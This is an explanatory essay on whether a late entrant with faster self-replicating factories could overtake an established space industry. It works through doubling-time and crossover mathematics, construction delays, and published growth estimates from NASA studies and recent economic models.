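# Can a latecomer with faster self-replicating factories overtake an established space industry?

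## Why a head start matters when machines build machines

A replicator is a machine, or a whole industrial system, that can make a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. Unlike living things, factories don't do this. A car plant makes cars, but other firms supply the presses, robots and steelwork needed to build a second plant. Engineers have mostly studied replicating factories as a way to industrialise space, because freight from Earth is expensive, while the Moon and the asteroids offer free sunlight, rock and room. A state or company that set up such a factory there could in principle grow an industry far larger than anything it could afford to launch. But if space industry grows by copying itself, it is not obvious that a latecomer can ever catch up.

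In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out what a machine would need to reproduce. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, describes his simplest model. A machine in a "sea" of spare parts picks up one part at a time, keeping those its memory tape calls for and throwing back the rest, until it has assembled a copy of itself. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. The model's weakness is that it assumes the parts already exist. A factory on the Moon would start from soil and sunlight, and it would have to produce every material, part and assembly technique it needs to operate. Engineers call this requirement closure, and a machine that doesn't meet it still depends on someone else's industry.

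A seed factory is the smallest starting set of machines from which a self-replicating industry can grow. The NASA study assumed a 100-ton seed on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one of the study's designs, a small circular seed that unpacks itself and spreads outward to a planned mature size. A seed can also start out incomplete. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) sets out a plan that needs as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon over about 20 years. At first, this equipment could not fully copy itself. Human operators would run it remotely to build successive rounds of better equipment on site, until it reached full closure and needed no operators. The plan ends with anything from 156 to 40,000 tonnes of industry, because compounding can greatly magnify differences in the starting assumptions.

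### Reinvestment and doubling time

Freitas and Merkle recount that a NASA advisory workshop in June 1979 estimated how much self-replication would speed up production on the Moon. The group considered how long 100 tons of machinery landed there would take to make a million tons of solar cells, enough to generate 500 gigawatts. It would take 6,000 years if the machinery only made solar cells, but less than 20 if it could also replicate itself.

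The non-replicating plant in this comparison makes a million tons in 6,000 years, or about 167 tons a year, which is more than one and a half times its own weight. Even at that rate it falls behind, because everything it makes leaves as product, so it never grows. The replicating plant uses its early years to make more plant. Growing from 100 tons to a million is a ten-thousandfold increase, or a little over thirteen doublings, which takes twenty years if the plant doubles every eighteen months.

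Robert Frosch, then NASA's administrator, presented the idea to a public audience in San Francisco that September. He suggested that 100 tons of machinery could reproduce for 20 years and grow into an industry that could make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. He thought engineers could develop the technology in about a decade. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the work, so his figures remain unconfirmed projections.

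The mathematics is that of compound interest. If an industry reinvests all its output and each unit of capacity adds new capacity at a continuous rate $g$, then after a time $t$ a starting capacity $K_0$ has become

$$K(t) = K_0\,e^{gt}.$$

Capacity has doubled when $e^{gt} = 2$, which gives the doubling time

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}.$$

An industry growing at a continuous rate of 1.386 a year, for example, doubles every 0.693 / 1.386 = 0.5 years, or every six months. After one year it is four times its original size.

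The industry grows at its full rate only if it reinvests everything. An owner who sells half the output halves the growth rate and so doubles the doubling time. Real replicators would also depart from the smooth curve for technical reasons. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA paper, outlines the mathematics of several exponential growth options and discusses the obstacles to them, including the problem of producing every kind of part.

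### A lead that never shrinks

Suppose that two industries plant identical seeds and use the same replicator generation, meaning a class of replicators that share one basic technology and therefore roughly one doubling time. The leader has a head start of $H$ years. When the follower has been growing for $t$ years, the leader has been growing for $t + H$, and the ratio of their capacities is

$$\frac{K_0\,2^{(t+H)/T}}{K_0\,2^{t/T}} = 2^{H/T}.$$

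The time $t$ cancels, so the ratio between the leader and the follower stays constant, and the follower is always where the leader was $H$ years earlier. The absolute gap, however, grows without limit. With a ratio of 32, when the follower has 100 tons, the leader has 3,200. One doubling later, the follower has 200 tons and the leader has 6,400.

What fixes the ratio is the head start counted in doublings, so the same number of calendar years can be trivial or overwhelming:

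| Doubling time | Leader's advantage from a 1-year head start | Leader's advantage from a 5-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 10¹⁸ times |

The last entry shows that the formula fails if growth continues long enough. A 100-ton seed that doubled every month for five years would weigh about a third as much as the planet Mercury, but the industry would run short of something it needs to grow long before then.

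In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, imagines a state that releases replicating machinery into space before anyone else. If the machinery doubles twelve times in a year, there is 4,096 times as much of it at the end. Rivals a year or so behind may by then have the same technology, but the first mover's robots could already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. Shulman thinks the gap could then last indefinitely, because the leader would hold the resources that further growth requires.

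A one-year head start allows twelve doublings, which would take the world economy about 180 years at its present pace of one doubling every fifteen years or so. No power that already had the machines would willingly forgo that much growth, so a gap this large has to come from a lag in invention, a rival's restrictions on key technology, or a failure to notice what the leader is doing.

Jordan Stone, who writes on the governance of space, has estimated how much a latecomer would have to spend to catch up. Stone considers a swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that power asteroid mines, which supply the material for more collectors. Stone estimates that the first mover's collecting area would be about 80 times its starting size after four years and about 150 times after five. A second mover starting at that point would have to invest the same multiple of the first mover's original investment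 to match it. If the first mover spent $500 million, catching up would cost $40 billion after a four-year delay and $75 billion after five years. Stone adds that building and launching so much hardware might take so long that nobody could catch up.

The estimate assumes that the first mover launches a ready-made array of collectors to start the loop, and that the second mover, whose collectors are no better, makes up the whole deficit through a larger opening investment. Stone's work on such swarms draws on a private reworking of a 2013 model, so outsiders cannot check the inputs. The multiples also do not follow a clean exponential. Eightyfold growth in four years implies a doubling about every seven and a half months, but the rise from 80 to 150 in the fifth year implies a doubling about every thirteen months. Both figures are rounded, but if growth does slow in this way, the opening investment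 a latecomer needs rises less steeply with delay than the simple formula suggests.

There is a more general reason to doubt that a lead would stay constant. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two economies competing in artificial general intelligence under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations, the economies converged because technology spread and capital was hard to add quickly. In others, better technology led to wider use, which brought more learning and investment, until a modest lead became extreme dominance. The constant ratio $2^{H/T}$ lies on the boundary between these outcomes. The gap closes if the follower can use the leader's designs to double slightly faster, and widens if a larger industry learns to build better machines.

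### What leapfrogging means

Leapfrogging means overtaking a leader by adopting a newer generation of technology. In space industry, the usual candidate is molecular manufacturing, a proposed method in which machines build things by precisely placing atoms or molecules. Factories that work this way might double much faster than ordinary ones that cast, cut and assemble metal.

Economists use the word "leapfrogging" more loosely. In the model of *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm that has fallen far enough behind gives up the standard way of innovating and tries a "crazy" one, but a single success by either method carries it past the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that a very slight lead can keep rivals out of a patent race altogether, but that competition can be vigorous when leapfrogging is possible.

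A patent race ends when someone gets the patent, but a race between self-replicating factories continues after a follower develops a design that doubles faster. The follower still has to outgrow everything the leader has built, while the leader keeps building. How long that takes depends on how much faster the new machines double.

A latecomer can also respond in ways that are easily confused with leapfrogging. One is to copy the leader's present machines, as Shulman's rivals do when they catch up with the technology a year late. Copying stops the latecomer from falling further behind in relative terms, but it doesn't bring it any closer, since equal machines have equal doubling times.

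A follower can also invest more by landing a bigger seed, but this works only once. The seed has to be $2^{H/T}$ times as large as the leader's original one, and that factor doubles with every doubling time the follower waits. Stone's $40 billion is a cost of this kind. A rich state competing with a small company may be able to afford it, particularly early on, and Sytsma likewise found that a follower gains substantially more by acting while the gap is still small.

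Slowing the leader down through sabotage, law or treaty is mathematically closer to leapfrogging, because it changes how fast the two sides grow relative to each other. But it doesn't improve the follower's own machines, and the effect lasts only as long as the restraint does. The restraint must also be one-sided. Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to hold back explosive growth because they fear one another, but an agreement that slowed everyone equally would preserve whatever ratio existed when it was signed.

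### The argument in four premises

The case that a latecomer could leapfrog an established space industry comes down to four premises:

1. A replicator generation with a much shorter doubling time than the leader's is possible.
2. The follower gets it sufficiently early.
3. The leader does not switch to it in time.
4. Enough raw material, energy and territory remain unclaimed for the follower to grow into.

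To overtake the leader, the follower needs much faster machines and an adoption lag, meaning a period when it uses them and the leader does not. Whether such machines are possible is a question of physics and engineering that doesn't depend on the rivals. The timing is harder, because an early start doesn't help if the leader starts just as early. If both sides switch on the same day, they again have the same doubling time, and the ratio between the sizes of their industries stays what it was that day.

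A large leader may be able to avoid such a lag, because it has more industry to devote to research, has a lot to lose, and can change its first design. The NASA team already expected that engineers could improve or reorganise successive copies of a lunar factory by remote control. However, a leader may also stay with an older technology because of what it has already built, learned or organised, which is known as lock-in, while a follower with no older factories has less to protect.

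A latecomer has to catch up before the unclaimed resources run out, and under exponential growth they run out with little warning. An industry that doubles every month and holds an eighth of the accessible asteroids will hold all of them three months later if nothing slows it.

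## How much faster the new machines must be

If a latecomer's machines double faster than the leader's, the latecomer gains ground from the first day, but the gain is hard to see for a long time. An industry a thousandth the size of its rival can double several times and still look negligible. How long the latecomer takes to catch up depends on the leader's initial size advantage and the two doubling times.

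Suppose that the follower's seed starts work with capacity $K_0$ and doubles every $T_2$. At that moment the leader's industry is $R$ times as large, and it doubles every $T_1$, which is longer. After a time $t$, the leader's capacity divided by the follower's is

$$\frac{R K_0\,2^{t/T_1}}{K_0\,2^{t/T_2}} = R\,2^{-t\left(1/T_2 - 1/T_1\right)}.$$

The follower draws level when this ratio falls to one, which happens when

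$$2^{t\left(1/T_2 - 1/T_1\right)} = R.$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives $t\,(1/T_2 - 1/T_1) = \log_2 R$. The bracket equals $(T_1 - T_2)/(T_1 T_2)$, so the crossover time is

$$t^* = \log_2 R \times \frac{T_1 T_2}{T_1 - T_2}.$$

The leader's advantage must halve $\log_2 R$ times before it disappears, and the fraction is the time each halving takes.

### Six months, one month and one week

If both sides began with identical seeds and the leader doubles every year, a leader 1,024 times as large as the follower's seed has a ten-year head start. The one-year doubling time is a round figure, not far from some published estimates for ordinary factories. For the follower to catch up, the leader's advantage has to halve ten times.

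| Follower's doubling time | Time to halve the leader's advantage | Crossover time | Follower's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 10 years | about 1,050,000 times |
| 1 month | 33 days | about 11 months | about 1,900 times |
| 1 week | 7.1 days | about 10 weeks | about 1,200 times |

With six-month machines, the follower takes ten years to catch up. The leader grows 1,024-fold in that time, so the follower has to grow about a million-fold, which requires enough unclaimed rock and sunlight. With one-week machines, the leader grows only about 15 per cent before the follower catches it, so the crossover takes little longer than ten of the follower's doublings.

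Small improvements achieve almost nothing. If the new machines double in 0.9 years instead of one, the same follower needs 90 years. To find out how fast the machines must be, it helps to fix a deadline $D$ and solve the formula for $T_2$:

$$T_2 = \frac{1}{1/T_1 + (\log_2 R)/D}.$$

To catch up with this leader within five years, a follower needs machines that double every four months. To catch up within one year, it needs machines that double every 33 days.

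The leader's size has a much weaker effect. If the follower lands a 100-ton seed when the leader already has 100 million tons of industry, the leader is a million times larger. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 19.9, so the advantage has to halve about twenty times instead of ten. With one-month machines, the follower catches up in about 22 months, 11 months later than it would against a leader nearly a thousand times smaller.

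In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled the world economy as a sum of exponentials, in which a faster mode of growth starts small and eventually outweighs a slower one. In one version, the hunting economy doubled every 230,000 years and the farming economy every 860 years, and farming became the larger of the two around 4700 BC. At those rates, a farming economy that began at a thousandth the size of the hunting economy would have needed about 8,600 years to match it. The prehistoric figures are crude, but farming populations do seem to have grown for several millennia before farming overtook hunting. Hanson points out that a new mode may exist in small quantities long before it noticeably affects total growth. Similarly, a follower in space still has only 1/32 of the leader's capacity halfway to the crossover in any of the three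 cases.

One side can gain on the other without better machines if it reinvests a larger share of its output. Damon Binder gives an example in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Two countries start at equal size, and each would grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvested all its output, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other. If a leader 1,024 times as large as its follower sold half its output instead of reinvesting it, the leader's doubling time would rise from one year to two. A follower that reinvested everything would then catch up in 20 years with the same machines, or in less than seven with machines that double in six months.

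### When the leader switches too

So far the leader has kept its old machines throughout, which is the most favourable case for the follower. Now suppose that the leader starts using the new generation after an adoption lag $A$, with a seed $s$ times as large as the one the follower started with. By then the follower's seed has grown by a factor of $2^{A/T_2}$. From that day the ratio between the two sides' new machines stays fixed. The follower stays ahead in new machines only if $2^{A/T_2}$ is greater than $s$, or

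$$A > T_2 \log_2 s.$$

The leader's old factories still count towards its total, but they double more slowly than the new machines, so their share of it keeps shrinking. In the long run, the side with more new machines has the larger industry.

A rich leader can afford a large seed. If its seed is 1,000 times the size of the follower's original seed, the lag has to exceed about ten doubling times. That is about ten weeks for machines that double every week, ten months for those that double every month, and five years for those that double every six months. If the seed is a billion times as large, the lag has to exceed about 30 doubling times, which is 30 weeks at the fastest of these speeds and 15 years at the slowest.

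The faster the new machines replicate, the less the leader's existing industry can make up for adopting them late. That industry lets the leader start with a larger seed, the initial set of new machines, but each doubling of the seed's size offsets only one doubling time of delay. A one-year lag cancels a fourfold advantage in seed size if the machines double every six months, and a 4,096-fold advantage if they double every month. If they double every week, the factor is about 4.5 million billion, far more than any seed could make up, although both sides would run short of resources well before growing that much.

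*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the military consequences of molecular manufacturing, likewise equates each lost generation of replicators with roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in force levels. It uses this ratio to explain why rivals with such machines would feel unable to wait even briefly once one of them had started to build up its forces.

A follower that only just meets the condition may have to wait a long time before it overtakes the leader's whole industry, old factories included. Let $q = s\,2^{-A/T_2}$ be the leader's stock of new machines as a fraction of the follower's. The follower's surplus of new machines then has to match the leader's old industry, which gives

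$$t^* = \frac{T_1 T_2}{T_1 - T_2} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{1-q}\right).$$

This formula applies when the leader switches before the follower has caught up, and it assumes that building the new seed doesn't slow the old industry. In the six-month case with $R$ = 1,024 and $s$ = 1,000, a lag of six years leaves the follower with about four times as many new machines as the leader, and the crossover moves only from 10 years to 10.4. A lag of five years leaves the follower 2.4 per cent ahead in new machines, and the crossover moves to more than 15 years. A lag of four years leaves the leader with almost four times as many new machines as the follower, which never catches up.

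### Construction delays

A doubling time of one week is plausible only if a new factory can start work almost as soon as the old one has made its parts. In practice, somebody has to ship the parts, assemble them and bring the plant into operation. There are physical limits on how fast some of this work can go, since concrete and furnace linings take time to cure. Binder uses a single-sector model of an economy to calculate how such delays affect growth.

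Let $K(t)$ be the working capital, meaning all the machines and buildings in use, and let each unit of it produce $p$ units of new capital a year. If the new capital were ready at once, the industry would grow at the rate $p$. With a delay of $d$ years, the capital that comes into use today is the output of the capital that was working $d$ years ago:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = p\,K(t-d).$$

To find a steady growth rate $g$, substitute $K(t) = K_0 e^{gt}$ into both sides:

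$$g K_0 e^{gt} = p K_0 e^{g(t-d)}.$$

Dividing by $K_0 e^{gt}$ leaves

$$g = p\,e^{-gd}.$$

The factor $e^{-gd}$ is the size of the industry $d$ years ago as a fraction of its size today. A fast-growing industry was much smaller when it made the parts that are now coming into use, so the same delay slows its growth more.

If the delay is much shorter than the doubling time, $gd$ is close to zero and $g$ is close to $p$. Better machines then speed up growth almost in proportion. To see what happens with long delays, take natural logarithms and rearrange:

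$$g = \frac{1}{d}\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{g}\right).$$

Productivity now appears only inside a logarithm, while the delay divides the whole expression. Because $g$ is on both sides, the exact answer requires the Lambert function $W$, where $W(x)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w = x$. The solution is $g = W(pd)/d$. It gives these doubling times for the machines discussed above:

| Doubling time without delay | With a 1-week delay | With a 1-month delay | With a 3-month delay |
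|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 weeks | 55 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 6 months | 27 weeks | 29 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 1 month | 5.0 weeks | 6.8 weeks | 10.3 weeks |
| 1 week | 1.6 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 5.4 weeks |

A three-month delay barely affects machines that would otherwise double every year, but it makes machines that would otherwise double every week take more than five weeks. If the delay stays at three months, replacing one-month machines with one-week machines only halves the doubling time, even though the one-week machines are over four times as productive.

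Three months is an optimistic figure for ordinary construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but most factories take one to two years. Binder sets the effective delay at about half the building time, because the first materials sit idle for the whole project and the last arrive just before it is finished. His estimates also confirm that delays matter less when growth is slow. In a detailed model based on American industrial data, delays of six months for equipment and two years for structures reduce growth by about two-fifths.

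Delays therefore protect the leader. If the leader is 1,024 times as large as the follower's seed and doubles every year, its own delays included, a follower with one-week machines needs ten weeks to draw level. A three-month delay in those machines raises this to about 60 weeks. If the leader later adopts the same machines with a seed 1,000 times as large as the follower's, the delay raises the head start the follower needs from ten weeks to about a year.

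A delay doesn't limit growth in this way if the new generation shortens it too. The growth rate is $W(pd)/d$, so machines that are ten times as productive and take a tenth as long to install double in number exactly ten times as fast. A new generation of replicators therefore has to be quick to assemble and start up as well as quick to produce parts.

Other growth models support the general pattern. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) studies how quickly an industry can expand without competition. Growth is limited by reinvestment when construction is quick and by construction time when it is slow. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (2008), Bambi proved that an economy with a construction delay has a single steady growth path, which it approaches through oscillations. A young industry would thus grow in bursts, and a crossover date calculated from its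 steady growth rate would be only approximate.

How tightly a delay limits growth depends on whether every project takes equally long. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a model in which investment turns into working capital gradually, some of it almost at once and some much later. If $1/\eta$ is the average delay and the industry reinvests everything, the growth rate solves $g^2 + \eta g = \eta p$, so

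$$g = \frac{-\eta + \sqrt{\eta^2 + 4\eta p}}{2}.$$

If delays are spread out, the growth rate for very productive machines is close to $\sqrt{\eta p}$, which rises much faster with productivity than the roughly logarithmic rate under a fixed delay. When the average delay is $1/p$, machines grow at 62 per cent of their no-delay rate if delays are spread out and 57 per cent if they are fixed. Machines a hundred times as productive, with the same average delay, grow about 15 times as fast if delays are spread out but only six times as fast if they are fixed. A real factory probably lies between these cases, because it can put some machines to work early but can't run without its slowest essential part.

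### Development, trade, attack and improvement

The crossover formula measures time from when the follower's seed begins to work, so it leaves out the years spent developing the seed. If development takes five years, a leader that doubles annually grows 32-fold in the meantime. Machines that double every month then need about 16 months to catch up instead of 11. Most of the delay is still the five years of development, so for very fast machines the length of the development programme matters far more than the catch-up time that follows.

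In *Total Nano Domination*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers whether the first group with self-replicating nanotechnology could take over the world. He argues that a one-week lead might not be enough, because the group would still have to design and debug everything it wanted its replicators to build. He also notes that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. By the time the follower's machines can make all of their own parts, the leader's may already make 90 per cent of theirs, so the adoption lag would have no obvious starting date.

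Buying that chip is a form of trade, which makes it harder to treat the two industries as separate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that countries which trade extensively grow more like one combined economy, and that laggards can copy technology that a leader worked hard to develop. In a race between replicators, if the follower gets the new machines first, the leader would be the one copying, and its lag in adopting them would end if the follower sold it the machines.

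Cutting off trade would also reduce output. Forethought imagines a sudden break that briefly reduces every country's output to a third. If only the follower's output fell that far, the leader's advantage would have to halve about 1.6 more times. This would take 11 more days with one-week machines and about 19 more months with six-month machines. A lasting cut in the follower's growth rate would set it back much more than a single loss of output.

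The leader might also attack. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warns that an established power may feel compelled to strike first if it sees a rival catching up quickly. An attack that destroyed 99.9 per cent of the follower's industry would set it back about ten weeks if its machines doubled every week, and about five years if they doubled every six months. To stop a follower with the fastest machines, the leader would have to destroy all of its industry or keep attacking.

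Finally, the formula holds both doubling times fixed, although engineers would go on improving the machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot technology may double in efficiency every one to four years. If each doubling in efficiency halves the leader's doubling time, the slowest of these rates would halve it in four years. Over those four years, a follower whose machines double every six months and never improve would reduce the leader's advantage from 1,024 times to about 220 times. The leader's machines would by then also double every six months, and its advantage would start to grow again. A follower whose machines double every month would still catch up in about 11 months, before the leader's improvements had made much difference.

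If both sides' machines improve at this rate, the follower with six-month machines catches up in a little under six years instead of ten, because the difference between the two growth rates also widens. A follower with only a modest speed advantage therefore has to keep improving its machines about as fast as the leader does, which may be difficult if a larger industry improves its machines faster.

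## Published doubling times for conventional factories

Most published doubling times for conventional factories lie between four months and two years. These figures come from engineering designs and economic statistics, since nobody has built a self-replicating industry and measured its doubling time.

### Factories designed for the Moon

The 1980 NASA summer study produced one of the most detailed designs, but its team assumed the doubling time instead of deriving it. Freitas and Gilbreath call the one-year replication time a "strawman", a provisional figure to design around. The team chose the seed's mass of 100 tons in a similar way. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, it lay between earlier estimates for other replicating factories, and the head of NASA had already used the number in public. Some of the chemical equipment was also close to its minimum workable size,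 so a much smaller seed would have needed a different design.

The team then estimated how heavy a factory would have to be to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year. The robots, chemical plant, workshops, computers and solar panels came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, and needed between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts. Since 100 tonnes lies within that range, the team considered the design tentatively feasible. The same range implies that the factory could take between about eight months and a year and a half to copy itself. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant, which has to extract every element the factory uses from lunar soil and might weigh between 15 and 76 tonnes.

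These are also working years. In its growth table, the team counts each one as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would sit idle during the two-week lunar night. A factory that copies itself in one working year therefore doubles every two calendar years.

Factories that help one another can grow faster. If each builds only its own replica, their number $N$ doubles every working year. If all of them work on the next replica together, they finish it in $1/N$ of a year, and it starts helping at once. Including a first year for unpacking the seed, the time needed to reach $N$ factories is then

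$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}.$$

For large $N$ this sum is close to $\ln N + 0.58$, so the number of factories grows about 2.72-fold each working year and doubles every 0.69 working years, or about 17 calendar months. After ten working years there are 12,367 factories instead of 512, although each is no more productive than before. The team's forecast that output could reach a million tons a year within ten working years depends on this kind of cooperation.

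Both growth rates assume that the factory can make all of its own parts. To prove that, engineers would have to list every screw, spring and rod, and show that the factory's workshops could make enough of each within a year. The team argued only that complete self-manufacture was plausible. Earlier studies of space manufacturing without replication had put attainable closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make, at 90 to 96 per cent, with microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments coming from Earth. The need for these imports, sometimes called "vitamin parts", doubles whenever the industry does. An industry of 100,000 tonnes would need 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of them for its next doubling, which is 40 to 100 times the mass of the original seed.

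The designers did not limit themselves to the technology of 1980. Freitas and Zachary (1981) required only that a dedicated research programme could conceivably develop the necessary processes within two decades. A 100-tonne factory still appears in a 2024 conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, which proposes launching only 10 tonnes and letting the seed grow to 100 before it copies itself. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so if the seed's mass doubled every two years, starting with the lighter seed would delay the first copy by nearly seven years.

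Philip Metzger and colleagues' plan that starts with 12 tonnes of lunar equipment has no single doubling time, because each round of machines is more capable than the last. In the smaller version, the industry reaches 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots, in about 20 years, doubling on average every five and a half years. In the larger version, launches totalling 41 tonnes speed up manufacturing, and the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. If that also takes 20 years, it doubles about every two years. These averages somewhat overstate the doubling time, because they are calculated as if all the landed equipment were present from the start.

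The 1980 review of the solar power satellite programme, which studied power stations in orbit, included a far more ambitious scheme with six doublings in under two years, or less than four months per doubling.

In their plan for a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg allow five years to turn raw material from Mercury into a working collector. This construction delay can be much longer than the swarm's doubling time. With the delay fixed at five years, the swarm doubles every five years if a collector takes 3.6 years to capture the energy needed to build another, and every year if it takes about 16 days.

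### Estimates from factory values and robot wages

Another approach starts from existing factories. In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how quickly machines could multiply if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, while physical technology stayed as it is.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Human labour adds to the cost of production, but Davidson and Hadshar expect automated factories to make up for that by running day and night. They also expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less.

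This estimate treats a factory's payback time as its doubling time, which ignores compounding. If new capital starts work immediately, a payback time of 2.1 years gives a doubling time of 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.5 years. Wear lengthens the doubling time, because some of the output has to replace worn-out machines.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate, to which they give less weight, is based on how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But the purchase price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over many years. To double the robot population every few months, manufacturers would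 have to pay for new factories almost at once and build them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

The note is explicitly rough and not quite consistent, since the main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year while the appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, but those industries could draw on workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

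### How an input-output table gives a growth rate

Neither method checks whether the factories make the right mix of goods, and an economy with twice as many lathes but no extra steel has not doubled. This can be checked with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

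A hypothetical economy has no workers and makes only steel and machines. Each machine contains two tonnes of steel. In a year, one machine can either produce four tonnes of steel or assemble two new machines from existing steel. A new machine therefore takes half a machine-year of steelmaking and half a machine-year of assembly, for a total of one machine-year. If all the machines are used to make more machines, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year and doubles every 0.69 years. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.9 and the doubling time rises to about 0.77 years.

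The economy can sustain this rate only if half its machines make steel and half assemble machines. Any other split produces either too little steel for the assembling machines or more than they can use, so the calculation has to find the best mix of industries along with the growth rate.

A real table extends this bookkeeping to hundreds of industries. Let $x$ be the list of their annual outputs. For each unit of output, the table $U$ gives the materials and services an industry uses up, $V$ the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and $C$ the equipment it must own. If the economy reinvests everything, its output has only three uses:

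$$x = Ux + Vx + gCx.$$

The last term is new equipment, since an industry growing at a rate $g$ has to add that fraction of its existing equipment every year. As $g$ rises, new equipment takes up more of the output, and the maximum growth rate is the one at which no output is left over. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate, and economists call it the von Neumann growth rate.

For *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated this rate from 2017 tables covering 398 American industries, together with official data on how much equipment they own and how fast it wears out. To replace human labour, Binder added one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. Each row below adds an assumption to those before it.

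| Assumption added | Plants staffed day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 a year (10 months to double) | 1.38 a year (6 months) |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Equipment takes 1 month to come into use, and buildings 6 | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
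| People consume a little under half the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns, doubling in about a year if it reinvested everything and in closer to two years if it saved moderately. Less detailed tables for other rich countries give broadly similar results. With free labour and plants running their present hours, the maximum growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable.

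The cost of replacing workers matters more than Binder suggests in the later article, which calls even a tenfold increase insignificant. In the original calculation, a tenfold increase lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

### Production methods for cheap labour

The one-year figure assumes that robots make everything the way American workers did in 2017. Later in the series, Binder allows the methods to change, but only to ones that exist or have existed. An automated factory doesn't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or lorries with cabs. Removing what exists only for human workers gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of nine and a half months, even with construction delays included.

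Robots and computers would also do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of current wages. Manufacturers could then use more labour and less machinery, run ordinary plants more like the best ones, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Combining all these changes, Binder gets growth rates of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, or a doubling about every six months.

Older production methods can shorten doubling times further. A steel mill that employed fifty workers in 1947 might have needed far less machinery per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. American manufacturers replaced workers with machines over those decades, which made sense while labour was expensive but more than halved the rate at which the economy could reproduce its own equipment. Binder therefore lets some industries use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Together with most of the other changes,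 this gives doubling times of four and a half to five months.

Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months. The savings on offices and other human facilities are the most certain. The other changes rely on rough estimates of how flexible industry is, and few products have stayed similar enough since 1947 to compare methods directly.

A leader might therefore halve its doubling time by reorganising its factories, without adopting a new replicator generation. If a leader 1,024 times as large as a follower's seed cuts its doubling time from a year to six months, a follower whose machines double every month needs 12 months to catch up instead of 11, and one whose machines double every six months never catches up.

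### When solar panels supply all the power

Most of these estimates assume fossil fuels, which a lunar or asteroid industry would not have. It would probably run on solar power, and a solar panel adds to the energy supply only after it has produced as much energy as it took to make. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel needs ten days to replace that energy, so an economy running on such panels cannot grow at a continuous rate above 10% a day, however good its other machines are.

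Growth is much slower with present solar panels. If they supply all the electricity, and electricity replaces all other fuels, Binder finds that the power industry takes 1.57 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including everything its suppliers use. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. Including the needs of every other industry lowers the maximum to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. With today's fuels, the same model gives 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about seven months.

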